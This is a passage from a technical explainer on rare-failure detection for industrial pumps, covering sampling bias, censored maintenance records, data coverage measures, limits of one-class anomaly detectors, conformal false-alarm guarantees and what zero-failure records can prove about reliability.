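DNV cautions that the result depends on the simulator matching the real system and on the assumed operating conditions being right. The method also needs a system that engineers can run under any conditions they choose. The pump's developer has only an archive, which can't be used to produce new examples of a failing bearing.

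### When the correction fails

The intercept correction rests on a simple identity. For a window with readings x,

odds of failure in the sample = true odds × P(kept | abnormal, x) / P(kept | normal, x).

In the enriched pump sample, the developer kept every abnormal window and about 1 in 100 normal ones, regardless of their readings. This multiplied the odds that a window is abnormal by about 100 at every reading, so subtracting ln 100 from the log-odds corrects for the enrichment.

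Suppose the archive holds 90% of the loud failures but only 10% of the quiet ones, because technicians recorded a failure only if they had heard something. The ratio is then 90 for loud windows and 10 for quiet ones. If the developer subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds for both, the estimated odds of failure are 10% too low for loud windows and a tenth of what they should be for quiet ones. The detector will tend to miss quiet failures, and a test on the same archive will hardly show these misses.

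King and Zeng give a medical version of this mistake. A researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with randomly selected Americans without the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the controls in having sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests. One remedy is to choose controls from people who took the same test and were found healthy, though the results then apply only to the kind of people who get tested. The pump's developer could similarly take normal windows only from pumps that technicians had inspected and passed. The other remedy is to measure whatever influenced the selection and include it in the model.

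Selection that depends on the readings causes trouble when nobody planned or recorded it, but it is harmless if the developer knows the selection probabilities. Wang and colleagues deliberately keep more of the normal examples that resemble abnormal ones, then adjust each example by the logarithm of its selection probability.

The correction also needs the true base rate. King and Zeng could count wars from historical lists, but a pump operator may not know how many faults went unnoticed. If half went unnoticed, the true base rate is 2 in 10,000, the intercept should fall by only 3.9, and an uncorrected score of 0.5 means a probability of 2% instead of 1%.

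No correction can make up for a fault type that has no examples. If the archive contains no cracked shafts, the developer has nothing to give a larger weight. Importance sampling likewise requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is.

### How maintenance and record-keeping select the data

Operating archives contain a good deal of unplanned selection, much of it due to maintenance. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, study fleets in which crews replace each part when it fails and all parts at fixed intervals. A scheduled replacement leaves a censored record, one that ends before the part has failed. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes most maintenance data sets as heavily censored and warns that discarding these records or treating them as failures biases the results.

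Ganesaraman and Kulkarni use the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes both kinds of record. For each period, it calculates the share of parts in service at the start that survived, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose 4 of 100 bearings fail in their first year, the crew then replaces 36 healthy ones on schedule, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail in their second year. The estimated chance of lasting two years is 96/100 × 54/60, or 86%. Using only the ten completed lifetimes would give an estimate of zero, because all ten of those bearings failed within two years.

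The calculation assumes that the 36 replaced bearings would have been as likely to fail as the 60 left in place. That is reasonable when crews replace parts on a fixed schedule, but they often replace a part because it sounds or looks worn. Suppose that over a year 10 bearings fail, a crew replaces 40 that it judges to be worn, and 50 survive. Those records are consistent with any failure rate without replacement from 10%, if none of the 40 would have failed that year, to 50%, if all of them would have.

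*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the general form of this problem, which is that analysts can't recover the distribution of failure times without an extra assumption about how maintenance relates to failure. One such assumption, random signs censoring, is that the crew's chance of catching a fault in time doesn't depend on when the part would have failed. A crew that watches older parts more closely would violate this assumption.

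Maintenance also changes which failures enter the archive. A crew that listens for noisy bearings prevents many noisy failures, so the archive contains mostly failures that gave little warning. If the operator then installs a detector and cuts back on inspections, the noisy failures return. The mix of failures no longer matches the detector's training data, even though the pumps haven't changed.

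The definition of failure is another source of error. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) contains records of one engine component in a fleet of trucks. Of the 23,550 trucks in the training set, 2,272 (9.6%) had the component repaired or replaced. The data set labels those components as failed and all others as healthy, so it counts precautionary replacements as failures. It would also label a component healthy if it broke the day after the study ended.

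Scania receives repair records only from its own workshop network, so Kharazian and colleagues limited the data to trucks with a complete service history there. Trucks repaired elsewhere may well fail at a different rate. The researchers also altered the repair rates before release to protect confidential information. The 9.6% therefore can't be used as the base rate that the correction for enrichment requires. Kharazian and colleagues note that manufacturers generally keep such data private, partly because it shows how often components fail.

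Ordinary maintenance logs are also unreliable records of what happened. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to relabel 16,316 work orders from 280 turbines, all filed by technicians as corrective or predictive work. The model gave 24.5% of them a different type, often reclassifying supposed repairs as routine servicing, inspections or resets. It could not determine the failure mode for 21%. Malyi checked a sample of 800 records and approved 87% of the maintenance types and 78% of the failure-mode results, so the new labels contain errors too. Because the study covered only work filed as corrective or predictive, it could not find repairs that had been recorded as routine jobs.

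When labels start too late, some abnormal windows are labelled normal. Suppose the pump's hundred abnormal windows cover the last 20 hours before each of the five breakdowns, but the damage actually began 200 hours before each. Another 900 abnormal windows are then labelled normal. They make up less than 0.1% of the normal data, but outnumber the labelled abnormal windows nine to one. They also distort the test results, because up to 900 of the detector's 9,999 apparent false alarms could be correct early warnings. Experiments are needed to determine how much this contamination harms training.

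Some failures disappear from the archive. If the operator scrapped the five pumps that failed and exports data only for pumps now in service, the export covers 109 pumps and no failures. An analyst who didn't know about the scrapped pumps would conclude that no pumps had failed.

### Putting a number on coverage

The simplest coverage measure is the share of filled cells in a table of operating conditions and pump states. The pump data fill 8 of 20 cells, or 40%. This figure depends on how finely the developer divides the domain, and a cell with four windows counts the same as one with 940,000. The measure also leaves out any pump state that has no column in the table, such as a cracked shaft.

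When a domain has too many cells to fill, developers can instead check how many combinations of a few parameters at a time the data covers, which is called k-projection coverage. Dividing six of the pump's parameters into four ranges each gave 4,096 full combinations but only 240 pairs of ranges from different parameters. A few dozen well-chosen windows could cover all 240 pairs and still leave over 4,000 full combinations empty. A fault that appears only when flow, temperature and inlet pressure are all unusual could go unrecorded even at 100% pair coverage.

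Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use this measure to choose new test images for systems that recognise stop signs and railway tracks. The measure can produce absurd combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so engineers have to discard those that are implausible or too hard to obtain. Sahu and Carlan then check whether the system does worse on the new images, and take worse performance as a sign that the images expose real weaknesses. They say that a considerable part of the input space remains untested even after the developer meets the coverage target, and they recommend monitoring the system in use to catch unfamiliar inputs.

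Such monitors often measure how far a new window lies from the nearest training example. This distance can be large for a healthy restart and small for a fault. With 25 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two healthy windows are typically about 7.1 units apart. A fault that shifts one feature by three standard deviations, which would be obvious on that feature's own chart, raises the typical distance only to 7.7.

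Distances describe one window at a time. To estimate how much of future operation will be unfamiliar, developers can use the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing. If f1 is the number of operating regimes that appear exactly once among n independent windows, then

estimated share of future time in unseen regimes = f1 / n.

If 20 regimes appear once each in 10,000 independent windows, about 0.2% of future time, or 17 hours a year for each pump, will fall in regimes the data don't contain. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this estimate works. We can remove each window in turn and check whether its regime still appears among the rest. It won't if that regime appeared only once, so the share of such windows, 20 in 10,000, estimates how often a new window will fall in an unseen regime.

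The estimate is close to right on average, but any single estimate can be off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at slightly over 0.6/n. For 10,000 windows, this means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points in the worst case, four times the estimate of 0.2%. With so few regimes appearing only once, the actual error is probably much smaller.

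Correlation between windows is a more serious problem. A pump that enters an unusual regime usually stays there for hours, so consecutive hourly windows record it several times. If each of the 20 rare regimes lasted 12 hours, none would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. Pananjady and colleagues construct an example in which the true unseen probability is at least three-quarters but the estimate stays below a quarter, however long the record. To correct for this, they remove each window together with a stretch of its neighbours before checking whether its regime appears in the remaining windows.

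A regime that appears once may still have too few examples for a model to learn. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore estimate the share of operation that falls in regimes with fewer than some minimum number of examples. With a minimum of five, they found that about 95% of operation was under-covered in both wearable motion-sensor data and data from 275 hospital admissions. This agreement is weak evidence for the general pattern they infer from it, because the result depends on how finely they defined the regimes, and coarser categories would have lowered either figure. Their calculations also used the proportions observed in the data, which give unseen regimes a probability of zero.

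Measures that weight regimes by operating time have a worse defect for a rare-failure detector, because they give faults almost no weight. If each cell of the pump table must have at least 500 windows, the cells that fall short account for only 200 of the million windows, 100 with hot inlet water and the 100 abnormal ones. Coverage by this measure is 99.98%, although 12 of the 20 cells are empty. All the faults together take up 0.01% of operating time, so a data set could omit every one of them and barely change its coverage score. Pal and colleagues propose also weighting each regime by the harm an error would cause. For the pump's faults to count as much as its normal operation, that weight would have to be about 10,000, and a fault that has never occurred would still add nothing to the score.

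The Good–Turing estimate is more informative when the developer applies it to failures instead of operating time. Of the pump's five failures, the leaking seal and the blocked inlet each occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of an unrecorded type is 2/5, or 40%. Counting the hundred abnormal windows instead of failures would have given zero, because every recorded type appears in at least five windows. Five failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the typical error could reach 35 percentage points if the worst-case formula holds for so small a sample.

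## What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Five failures are too few to learn from, and the next one may be a type that isn't in the archive. The pump's developer could therefore use one-class training, in which the detector learns only from healthy windows and raises an alarm for anything unlike them.

### Drawing a boundary around healthy readings

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate must treat 99% of healthy readings as normal, but infinitely many regions contain 99% of those readings, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If healthy vibration readings follow a bell curve, the detector could raise an alarm for the highest and lowest 0.5%, or for a narrow band in the middle that also holds 1%. Both choices give the same false alarm rate, but the second would miss extremely high and low readings.

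The usual choice is the minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds the required share of healthy readings. It covers the places where healthy readings are densest, because replacing part of it with a denser area of the same size would capture more readings. The developer can therefore estimate the density of healthy readings, p(x), and find the threshold ρ for which 99% of them have p(x) > ρ. The region where p(x) > ρ is called a density level set, and any reading outside it triggers an alarm.

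### Reconstruction error in place of density

Density is hard to estimate when each window has dozens of features, so many detectors use reconstruction error instead. An autoencoder is a neural network whose first half compresses the readings x into fewer numbers and whose second half uses those numbers to reconstruct the readings as x̂. The developer trains it on healthy data to minimize the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². To compress well, the network has to use regularities in the data, so a fault that breaks one of them should produce a large error.

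When a pump runs at fixed speed, opening a valve raises flow and lowers outlet pressure. If each is measured in standard deviations from its healthy average and their correlation is −0.95, the two deviations nearly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.32.

The impeller, the rotating part that drives the water, then wears down, and flow and pressure both settle 1.5 below average. Each reading is unremarkable on its own, but their sum is −3, about 9.5 standard deviations from its healthy average of zero.

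The table compares three detectors on this fault and on three other invented situations. The autoencoder is linear and compresses the two readings into one number.

| Situation | Flow | Pressure | Separate limits at ±3 | Joint density | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, valve opened | +1.5 | −1.5 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Worn impeller | −1.5 | −1.5 | Missed | Alarm | Alarm |
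| Burst outlet pipe | +6 | −6 | Alarm | Alarm | Missed |
| Healthy, running slowly | −1.5 | −1.5 | No alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

The autoencoder has learned the line along which pressure falls as flow rises. It catches the worn impeller, whose readings lie well off that line. The burst pipe's readings are extreme but lie exactly on the line, so the autoencoder reproduces them perfectly and raises no alarm. A wider autoencoder that kept two numbers instead of one could copy both sensor readings, so it would also miss the worn impeller.

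In *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) explain that this weakness arises because reconstruction error measures whether a model can reproduce a state, not how likely a healthy system is to be in it. In their tests, two reconstruction-based detectors ranked such faults no better than chance. They propose scoring density instead of reconstruction error.

In *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether their detector could detect broken relationships between sensors. They took healthy windows from simulated turbofan engines and replaced one group of sensor values with values from another healthy window. The detector gave the altered windows much higher scores, even though each reading was normal on its own and only the combination was abnormal. Real wear may break these relationships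 more gradually than the swap did.

Joint density is also less reliable for detecting mild faults when there are many sensors because, as with distances between windows, a clear shift in one relationship barely changes a score that combines dozens of features. Apartsin and Aperstein therefore divide a plant's sensors into closely related groups, score each group separately and combine the results.

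### When a rare healthy state looks like a fault

In the table, the slow-running pump has the same flow and pressure readings as the pump with the worn impeller. If operators seldom slow the pump down, a detector that uses only those two readings will flag this legitimate state as a fault.

A detector can raise many such false alarms and still have a low overall false alarm rate. *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020) gives an example with two healthy regimes, which make up 97% and 3% of the data. A density detector with a 5% false alarm rate may flag nearly every reading from the rarer regime, because density is low throughout that regime. In the pump data, start-ups and shutdowns make up 0.2% of windows, so a detector could flag every one of them and still meet a 1% false alarm target.

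Keevers proposes training and calibrating a separate detector for each regime, and raising an alarm only when all of them do. This keeps the false alarm rate in each regime at or below the chosen level, even if the mix of regimes changes, but it raises the miss rate. For example, a detector trained on slow running accepts the worn impeller's readings as normal, so the combined detector misses the fault. Adding a speed sensor would help, unlike collecting more flow and pressure data.

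### The hidden assumption about failures

Which region counts as the minimum-volume set depends on how size is measured. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) make this choice explicit by measuring the density of normal data relative to a reference distribution µ, which the developer chooses. The detector raises an alarm wherever this relative density, h(x), is at or below a threshold ρ.

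They then prove that finding this region is equivalent to a classification task. The developer labels the real healthy windows "normal", then generates ρ artificial windows from µ for every real one and labels them "abnormal". The best possible classifier calls a window normal exactly when h(x) > ρ. The reference distribution µ therefore serves as the failure distribution when the developer has no examples of failures.

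Many common methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform µ. For the pump, this means assuming that a failure is equally likely to produce any combination of flow and pressure, but real failures often start close to healthy operation and move away from it in particular directions.

Artificial failures drawn uniformly at random also make misleading tests. Keevers found that detectors trained on images of handwritten digits could tell digits from uniform random images almost perfectly, but had limited ability to recognise realistic anomalies.

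The choice of measurement scale also affects which readings the detector ranks as more abnormal. Suppose healthy vibration has a median of 1 mm/s and its natural logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Measured in mm/s, a reading of 3 has about one-seventh the density of a reading of 0.2, so the detector ranks 3 as more abnormal. On a logarithmic scale, 3 has twice the density of 0.2, so the ranking reverses.

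Le Lan and Dinh prove a general version. If continuous readings have a positive density throughout a convex region (one without dents or holes), developers can use a reversible change of scale to give the points almost any densities they choose. This holds even if they know the true density perfectly, so a more accurate density model cannot solve the problem.

If p(x) is the density of normal readings and q(x) is the density of failures, a detector can rank readings by the ratio p(x)/q(x), which doesn't depend on the units of measurement. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ranking gives the lowest possible miss rate at each false alarm rate. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such ratios are the principled method rather than a fix for density scores. But a developer without examples of failures has to guess q, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge.

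### Why normal data cannot limit the miss rate

Healthy data alone cannot show what fraction of failures a detector will miss. A detector whose no-alarm region holds 99% of healthy readings would miss every failure if all failure readings fell inside that region, and none if they all fell outside it. The healthy data would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of it cannot bring the upper limit on the miss rate below 100%.

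This could happen with a real pump. A crack in the shaft might leave flow and pressure unchanged until the shaft snaps.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a related result in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. For essentially any score that reduces several readings to one number, there are failure distributions that the detector catches no more often than it flags healthy data. In one of their examples, two readings vary independently in normal operation but always deviate in the same direction in the abnormal case. The density depends only on the readings' distance from the centre, and that distance has the same distribution in both cases, so the scores do too.

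The theorem applies to decisions about one window at a time. An operator who looked at a month of windows would soon notice that the two readings always moved together. A different score could also catch this fault, but it would miss others.

A frozen sensor is a more familiar example. Suppose a healthy window contains 60 independent readings scattered around an average, and the sensor then sticks at exactly that average. A window of stuck readings has the highest possible density, so a detector that alarms only on low density will never flag it. A detector could catch it by checking the sum of squared deviations, in standard units, which is zero for the stuck window and about 60, give or take 11, for a healthy one.

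*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes a test that would catch the frozen sensor, because it checks whether an input's density is typical of the training data, not just whether it is high. Zhang and colleagues object that the typical region is an arbitrary choice, since other regions of the same size hold just as much of the data. They are right if we consider only the healthy data. The reason to prefer the typicality test for a pump comes from what engineers know about failures, namely that sensors freeze.

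Theorists disagree about why density detectors fail in practice. Image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, for example, give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures like those they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the estimated density. They imagine a million equally likely normal states and 10,000 abnormal ones that never occur in normal operation. A model that wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the abnormal states gives each one a higher probability than any normal state. Its average log-likelihood on normal data falls by only 0.01, so the error would be hard to notice in the usual check of model quality.

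On this view, a perfect density model would completely separate normal and abnormal states, whatever the units, because abnormal states have zero probability in normal operation. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this, since even slight random noise makes the two groups overlap. Overlap is the more realistic assumption for early warnings from a pump. Sensors are noisy and damage starts small, so the first faulty windows will look much like healthy ones.

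### Conditions that make detection learnable

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the training distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a method trained only on normal data can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error, given enough data. The method must do this for every pairing of normal and failure distributions under consideration.

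No method can learn to detect failures from normal data alone if any distribution of normal readings can be paired with any distribution of failures. For most models of limited complexity, this remains impossible even when normal and abnormal readings never overlap. Learning becomes possible in more restricted settings. For example, when the developer considers only a finite number of normal distributions and the readings are bounded, learning is possible if and only if a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on both the normal data and every failure distribution that might accompany them. Because this condition partly concerns failures, normal data alone cannot confirm it.

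The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reaches similar conclusions for a measure of how well the scores rank abnormal readings above normal ones, which does not depend on the alarm threshold. It concludes that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when OOD detection can be learned, but also found more cases in which it can. They distinguish between methods that need a number of examples fixed in advance and methods that eventually succeed but have no preset limit on how many examples they may need.

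| Assumption about healthy and faulty readings | Can a detector learn to separate them? | Can the developer fix the number of windows in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not in general | No |
| They stay more than a known distance apart | Yes, by accepting readings within that distance of a healthy example | Yes, if the healthy region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and one group's density changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes, by accepting small areas around healthy examples, or areas of high density | Yes, if the healthy region has a known maximum size |
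| They never overlap, and healthy readings have a density over a convex region | Yes, by accepting everything between healthy examples | Not in general |

For the first row, they show that no method can guarantee an overall error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of abnormal cases. At the pump's base rate of 0.01%, this limit is 0.009999%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an error of 0.01%, so the best guarantee is practically no better than having no detector.

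The second row is more encouraging, but it can require an enormous number of windows. If the known distance is a tenth of each feature's range, a few dozen well-placed windows might cover the full range of two features, but covering 25 features would take more than 10^25. Healthy readings usually occupy only a small part of that space, which is one reason detectors can work in practice. The developer still needs a source other than healthy data to determine the distance.

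Unlabelled operating data can also be informative, because they may contain faults that nobody has identified. In *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, Klüttermann and Müller (2025) compared known normal data with unlabelled data to see when a statistical test could show that the unlabelled data contained any anomalies. In over three million tests on artificial data, a 50% chance of detecting their presence required about c/ν² unlabelled examples, where ν is the share of anomalies and c ranged from about 2 for the best detection method to 30 for the worst.

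At the pump's base rate, even the best method would need 200 million windows. With only one million windows, about 1,400 would have to be abnormal, but the pump has 100. The rule describes a pattern in the simulations and may not hold for every fault. A single window with an unmistakable reading, such as the burst pipe's, could be enough.

### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

Normal data can support a guarantee about false alarms. The developer sets aside 999 healthy windows that played no part in training and scores them with the finished detector. Each new window then receives a conformal p-value:

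p = (1 + number of calibration windows with an equal or higher score) / 1,000.

The detector raises an alarm when p is 0.01 or less, which happens when at most nine calibration windows score at least as high as the new one. If the new window is healthy and resembles the calibration windows, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten, and so causing a false alarm, is therefore 1%. Tied scores can only lower this chance. The 1% limit holds whatever the shape of the data or the quality of the model.

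The 1% is an average over possible sets of calibration windows. With any one set of 999 independent windows, the long-run false alarm rate would usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the developer can't use this set for targets below 0.1%. A false alarm rate of 0.01%, roughly the rate at which half the pump's alarms would be real, would require at least 9,999 calibration windows.

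The guarantee also depends on new healthy windows resembling the old ones. Consecutive hourly windows from one pump would cover only six weeks, and perhaps one season. Hodge and colleagues list other reasons data change after deployment, such as a worn sensor mounting that adds vibration, or software that reads Fahrenheit values as Celsius.

Even without such changes, the 1% false-alarm rate applies to all healthy windows together. The calibration set would contain about two start-ups or shutdowns, so the detector could flag every start-up without breaking the guarantee. Calibrating each operating condition separately would prevent this, provided each has enough data. A 1% target needs at least 99 windows, so the pump's 100 windows with hot inlet water are just enough.

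The calculation gives no information about how many faulty windows the detector misses. A detector that assigned every window a random score would still satisfy the guarantee, because it would raise false alarms on 1% of healthy windows, but it would miss 99% of faulty ones.

### What physics and failure modes add

Engineers usually know a good deal about how pumps fail, and this knowledge can replace the arbitrary reference distribution. Flow rises in proportion to speed and pressure in proportion to speed squared, so the developer can divide flow by speed and pressure by speed squared before training the detector. The slow-running pump's readings then fit the usual relationship between flow and pressure, while the worn impeller's readings stay below it.

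Knowledge of failure modes can also limit the miss rate. Suppose engineers have established that serious impeller wear lowers the speed-corrected pressure by at least 5% at a given flow. In healthy windows, that pressure is normally distributed around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1%. If the alarm sounds at 3% below the expected value, the false alarm rate is about 0.13% per window. If the pressure in worn pumps varies in the same way, the miss rate for serious wear is at most 2.3% per window.

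The 1% in this calculation came from normal data, but the 5% had to come from design calculations, tests or earlier failures. If serious wear sometimes lowered pressure by only 2%, the detector would miss 84% of the windows with that smaller drop.

A few abnormal examples can help set the alarm threshold. Nie and colleagues train their model on normal data, then use as few as one or two abnormal windows to set the threshold without changing the model. This relies on later faults differing from normal at least as much as the recorded ones do, which is even less certain with two recorded failures than with five.

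Physics and failure-mode knowledge are sufficient when engineers have identified the fault, the sensors measure something it changes, and the engineers know the smallest change that matters. The physical relationship must also hold in the detector's operating conditions. Impeller wear can meet all these requirements. A cracked shaft may meet none of them on a pump whose sensors measure only flow, pressure and speed, though a vibration sensor might help. For a fault nobody has thought of, engineers have no smallest change to put into the calculation, so the upper limit on the miss rate is again 100%.

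## How much a record without failures proves

If the operator had found no failures in the million pump hours, those hours would be a zero-failure record, a period of operation or testing in which nobody observed a failure. Makers of reliable equipment often have little other operating evidence, so they cite such records to argue that a system is safe.

### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose debris blocks a pump's inlet at random, on average once per 1,000 hours. The chance of no blockage in t hours is e^(−t/1,000), which is 0.90 for 100 hours and 0.05 for 3,000 hours. A pump with this problem is therefore almost as likely as one without it to run for 100 hours without a blockage, but is unlikely to run for 3,000 hours without one.

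Bayes' rule turns these chances into a probability that the problem exists:

odds after the quiet period = odds before × P(silence | problem) / P(silence | no problem).

If the problem doesn't exist, the record is certain to show no failures, so the denominator is 1. The table shows the result for an engineer who initially gave the problem a 50% chance of existing. The last row assumes that operators notice only one blockage in five, so they notice an average of one per 5,000 hours.

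| Quiet hours | Blockages noticed | Chance of silence if the problem exists | Probability of the problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 0.90 | 48% |
| 3,000 | All | 0.05 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.55 | 35% |

If someone could have noticed an event, a lack of reports is evidence that it didn't happen, though the evidence may be very weak. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only when nobody could have noticed the event, because a lack of reports is then equally likely whether or not it happened.

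The same reasoning applies when a detector raises no alarm. In the pump example, 5 of the 989,906 windows without an alarm were abnormal, or about 1 in 198,000, compared with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A window without an alarm is therefore about 20 times less likely to be abnormal than the base rate. If the detector missed 45% of abnormal windows instead of 5%, the probability would fall only to about 1 in 22,000.

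### Recorded, occurred, possible

People who cite a record without failures often confuse three claims: that nobody recorded a failure, that no failure occurred, and that no failure can occur.

An archive with no failures shows only that nobody recorded one. To conclude that none occurred, the operator also has to know how likely a failure was to be recorded. If that probability is 80%, a single failure would be missing from the archive one time in five. An archive can also lack failures because crews replace worn parts early, which prevents failures without making the parts more durable.

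No period of operation without failures can prove that failure is impossible, because a low enough failure rate is consistent with any such record. A pump fleet that fails once per 10 million hours on average has about a 90% chance of running for a million hours without a failure.

### The rule of three

Engineers usually want an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each hour carries the same probability of failure, p, and the hours are independent. The chance of n quiet hours is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

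(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, ln 0.01 is about −4.6 and the bound is about 4.6/n. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies these multiples to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For example, a claim of fewer than one failure per 10 million hours needs 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence or 46 million at 99%.

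A million pump hours without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 failures per million hours, or one per 333,000 hours. The ordinary nuclear plant pumps in Ma's records failed about once per 354,000 hours, which is slightly below that bound, so the record would not quite show that the operator's pumps were better. A fleet with the ordinary failure rate would have about a 6% chance of running a million hours without a failure.

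The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the rate, as in the blockage example.

A detector's miss rate can be measured only on failures, so a million hours without a pump failure would set no limit on it. If five failures had occurred and the detector had caught them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate m would come from (1 − m)^5 = 0.05, which gives 45%. The shortcut 3/n would give 60%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials. To bring the bound below 5%, the detector would have to catch 59 failures in a row, which would take about 12 years at five failures a year. If those failures were all worn bearings, the record would still set no limit on how often the detector misses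 cracked shafts.

### Failure rates too low to test

Showing that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which the 114 pumps would need 3,000 years to accumulate. Civil aviation has such a target for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that just met this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

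In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

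Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the failure rates measured after successive bug fixes to predict the rate after further fixes. They fitted such a model to six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue to the target rate. Even under that assumption, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take 45,000 to 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

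Testing faster than real time helps if a system receives inputs rarely. If it receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 32 years instead of 1.1 million. A pump detector that scores one window an hour receives inputs this rarely, but the pumps still have to produce the windows in real time.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction, asking what an observer should expect after a quiet period. For someone with no prior belief about the failure rate, they calculated that

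probability of t more quiet hours = t0 / (t0 + t),

where t0 is the number of quiet hours so far. After a million quiet pump hours, the chance of another 100,000 is 91%, but the chance of another million is only 50%. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion quiet hours must first see a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found that prior belief can fill this gap only by doing nearly all the work. To justify an even chance of a million quiet hours after a test of 1,000, the observer has to believe in roughly that figure before the test begins.

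A developer's good history provides only limited assurance about the next system. If all n earlier projects met their reliability targets, and the observer started with no opinion of the development method, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%, so the new system still has about an 8% chance of missing its target.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was at least this safe. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate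 requires about 96 deaths. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 years to cover the shorter distance and 400 years to cover the longer one.

No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). Even 10 million miles without a death would have left the upper bound on the death rate at 28 times the human rate.

Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the 400-year figure silly in a mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025). He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that the RAND study was about whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Jones's arithmetic is correct, but the safety of a fleet that size can be measured only after the public has been exposed to the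 risk.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on public roads, and a Bayesian calculation can take that reason into account. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that engineers often choose a prior for mathematical convenience. When there are few or no failures in the data, that choice can largely determine the result.

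In conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer specifies only the part of the prior they can defend, and the analysis then assumes the least favourable complete prior that fits it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version of this method. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the RAND problem in four steps.

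1. State the prior belief. The developer is 90% confident, before road testing, that the car's fatality rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate. This confidence might come from a simple backup safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.
2. State the claim. The developer wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, the human rate.
3. Find the worst-case prior. It puts the whole 90% at ε, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a car that only just fails the requirement is the one most likely to get through the test without a death.
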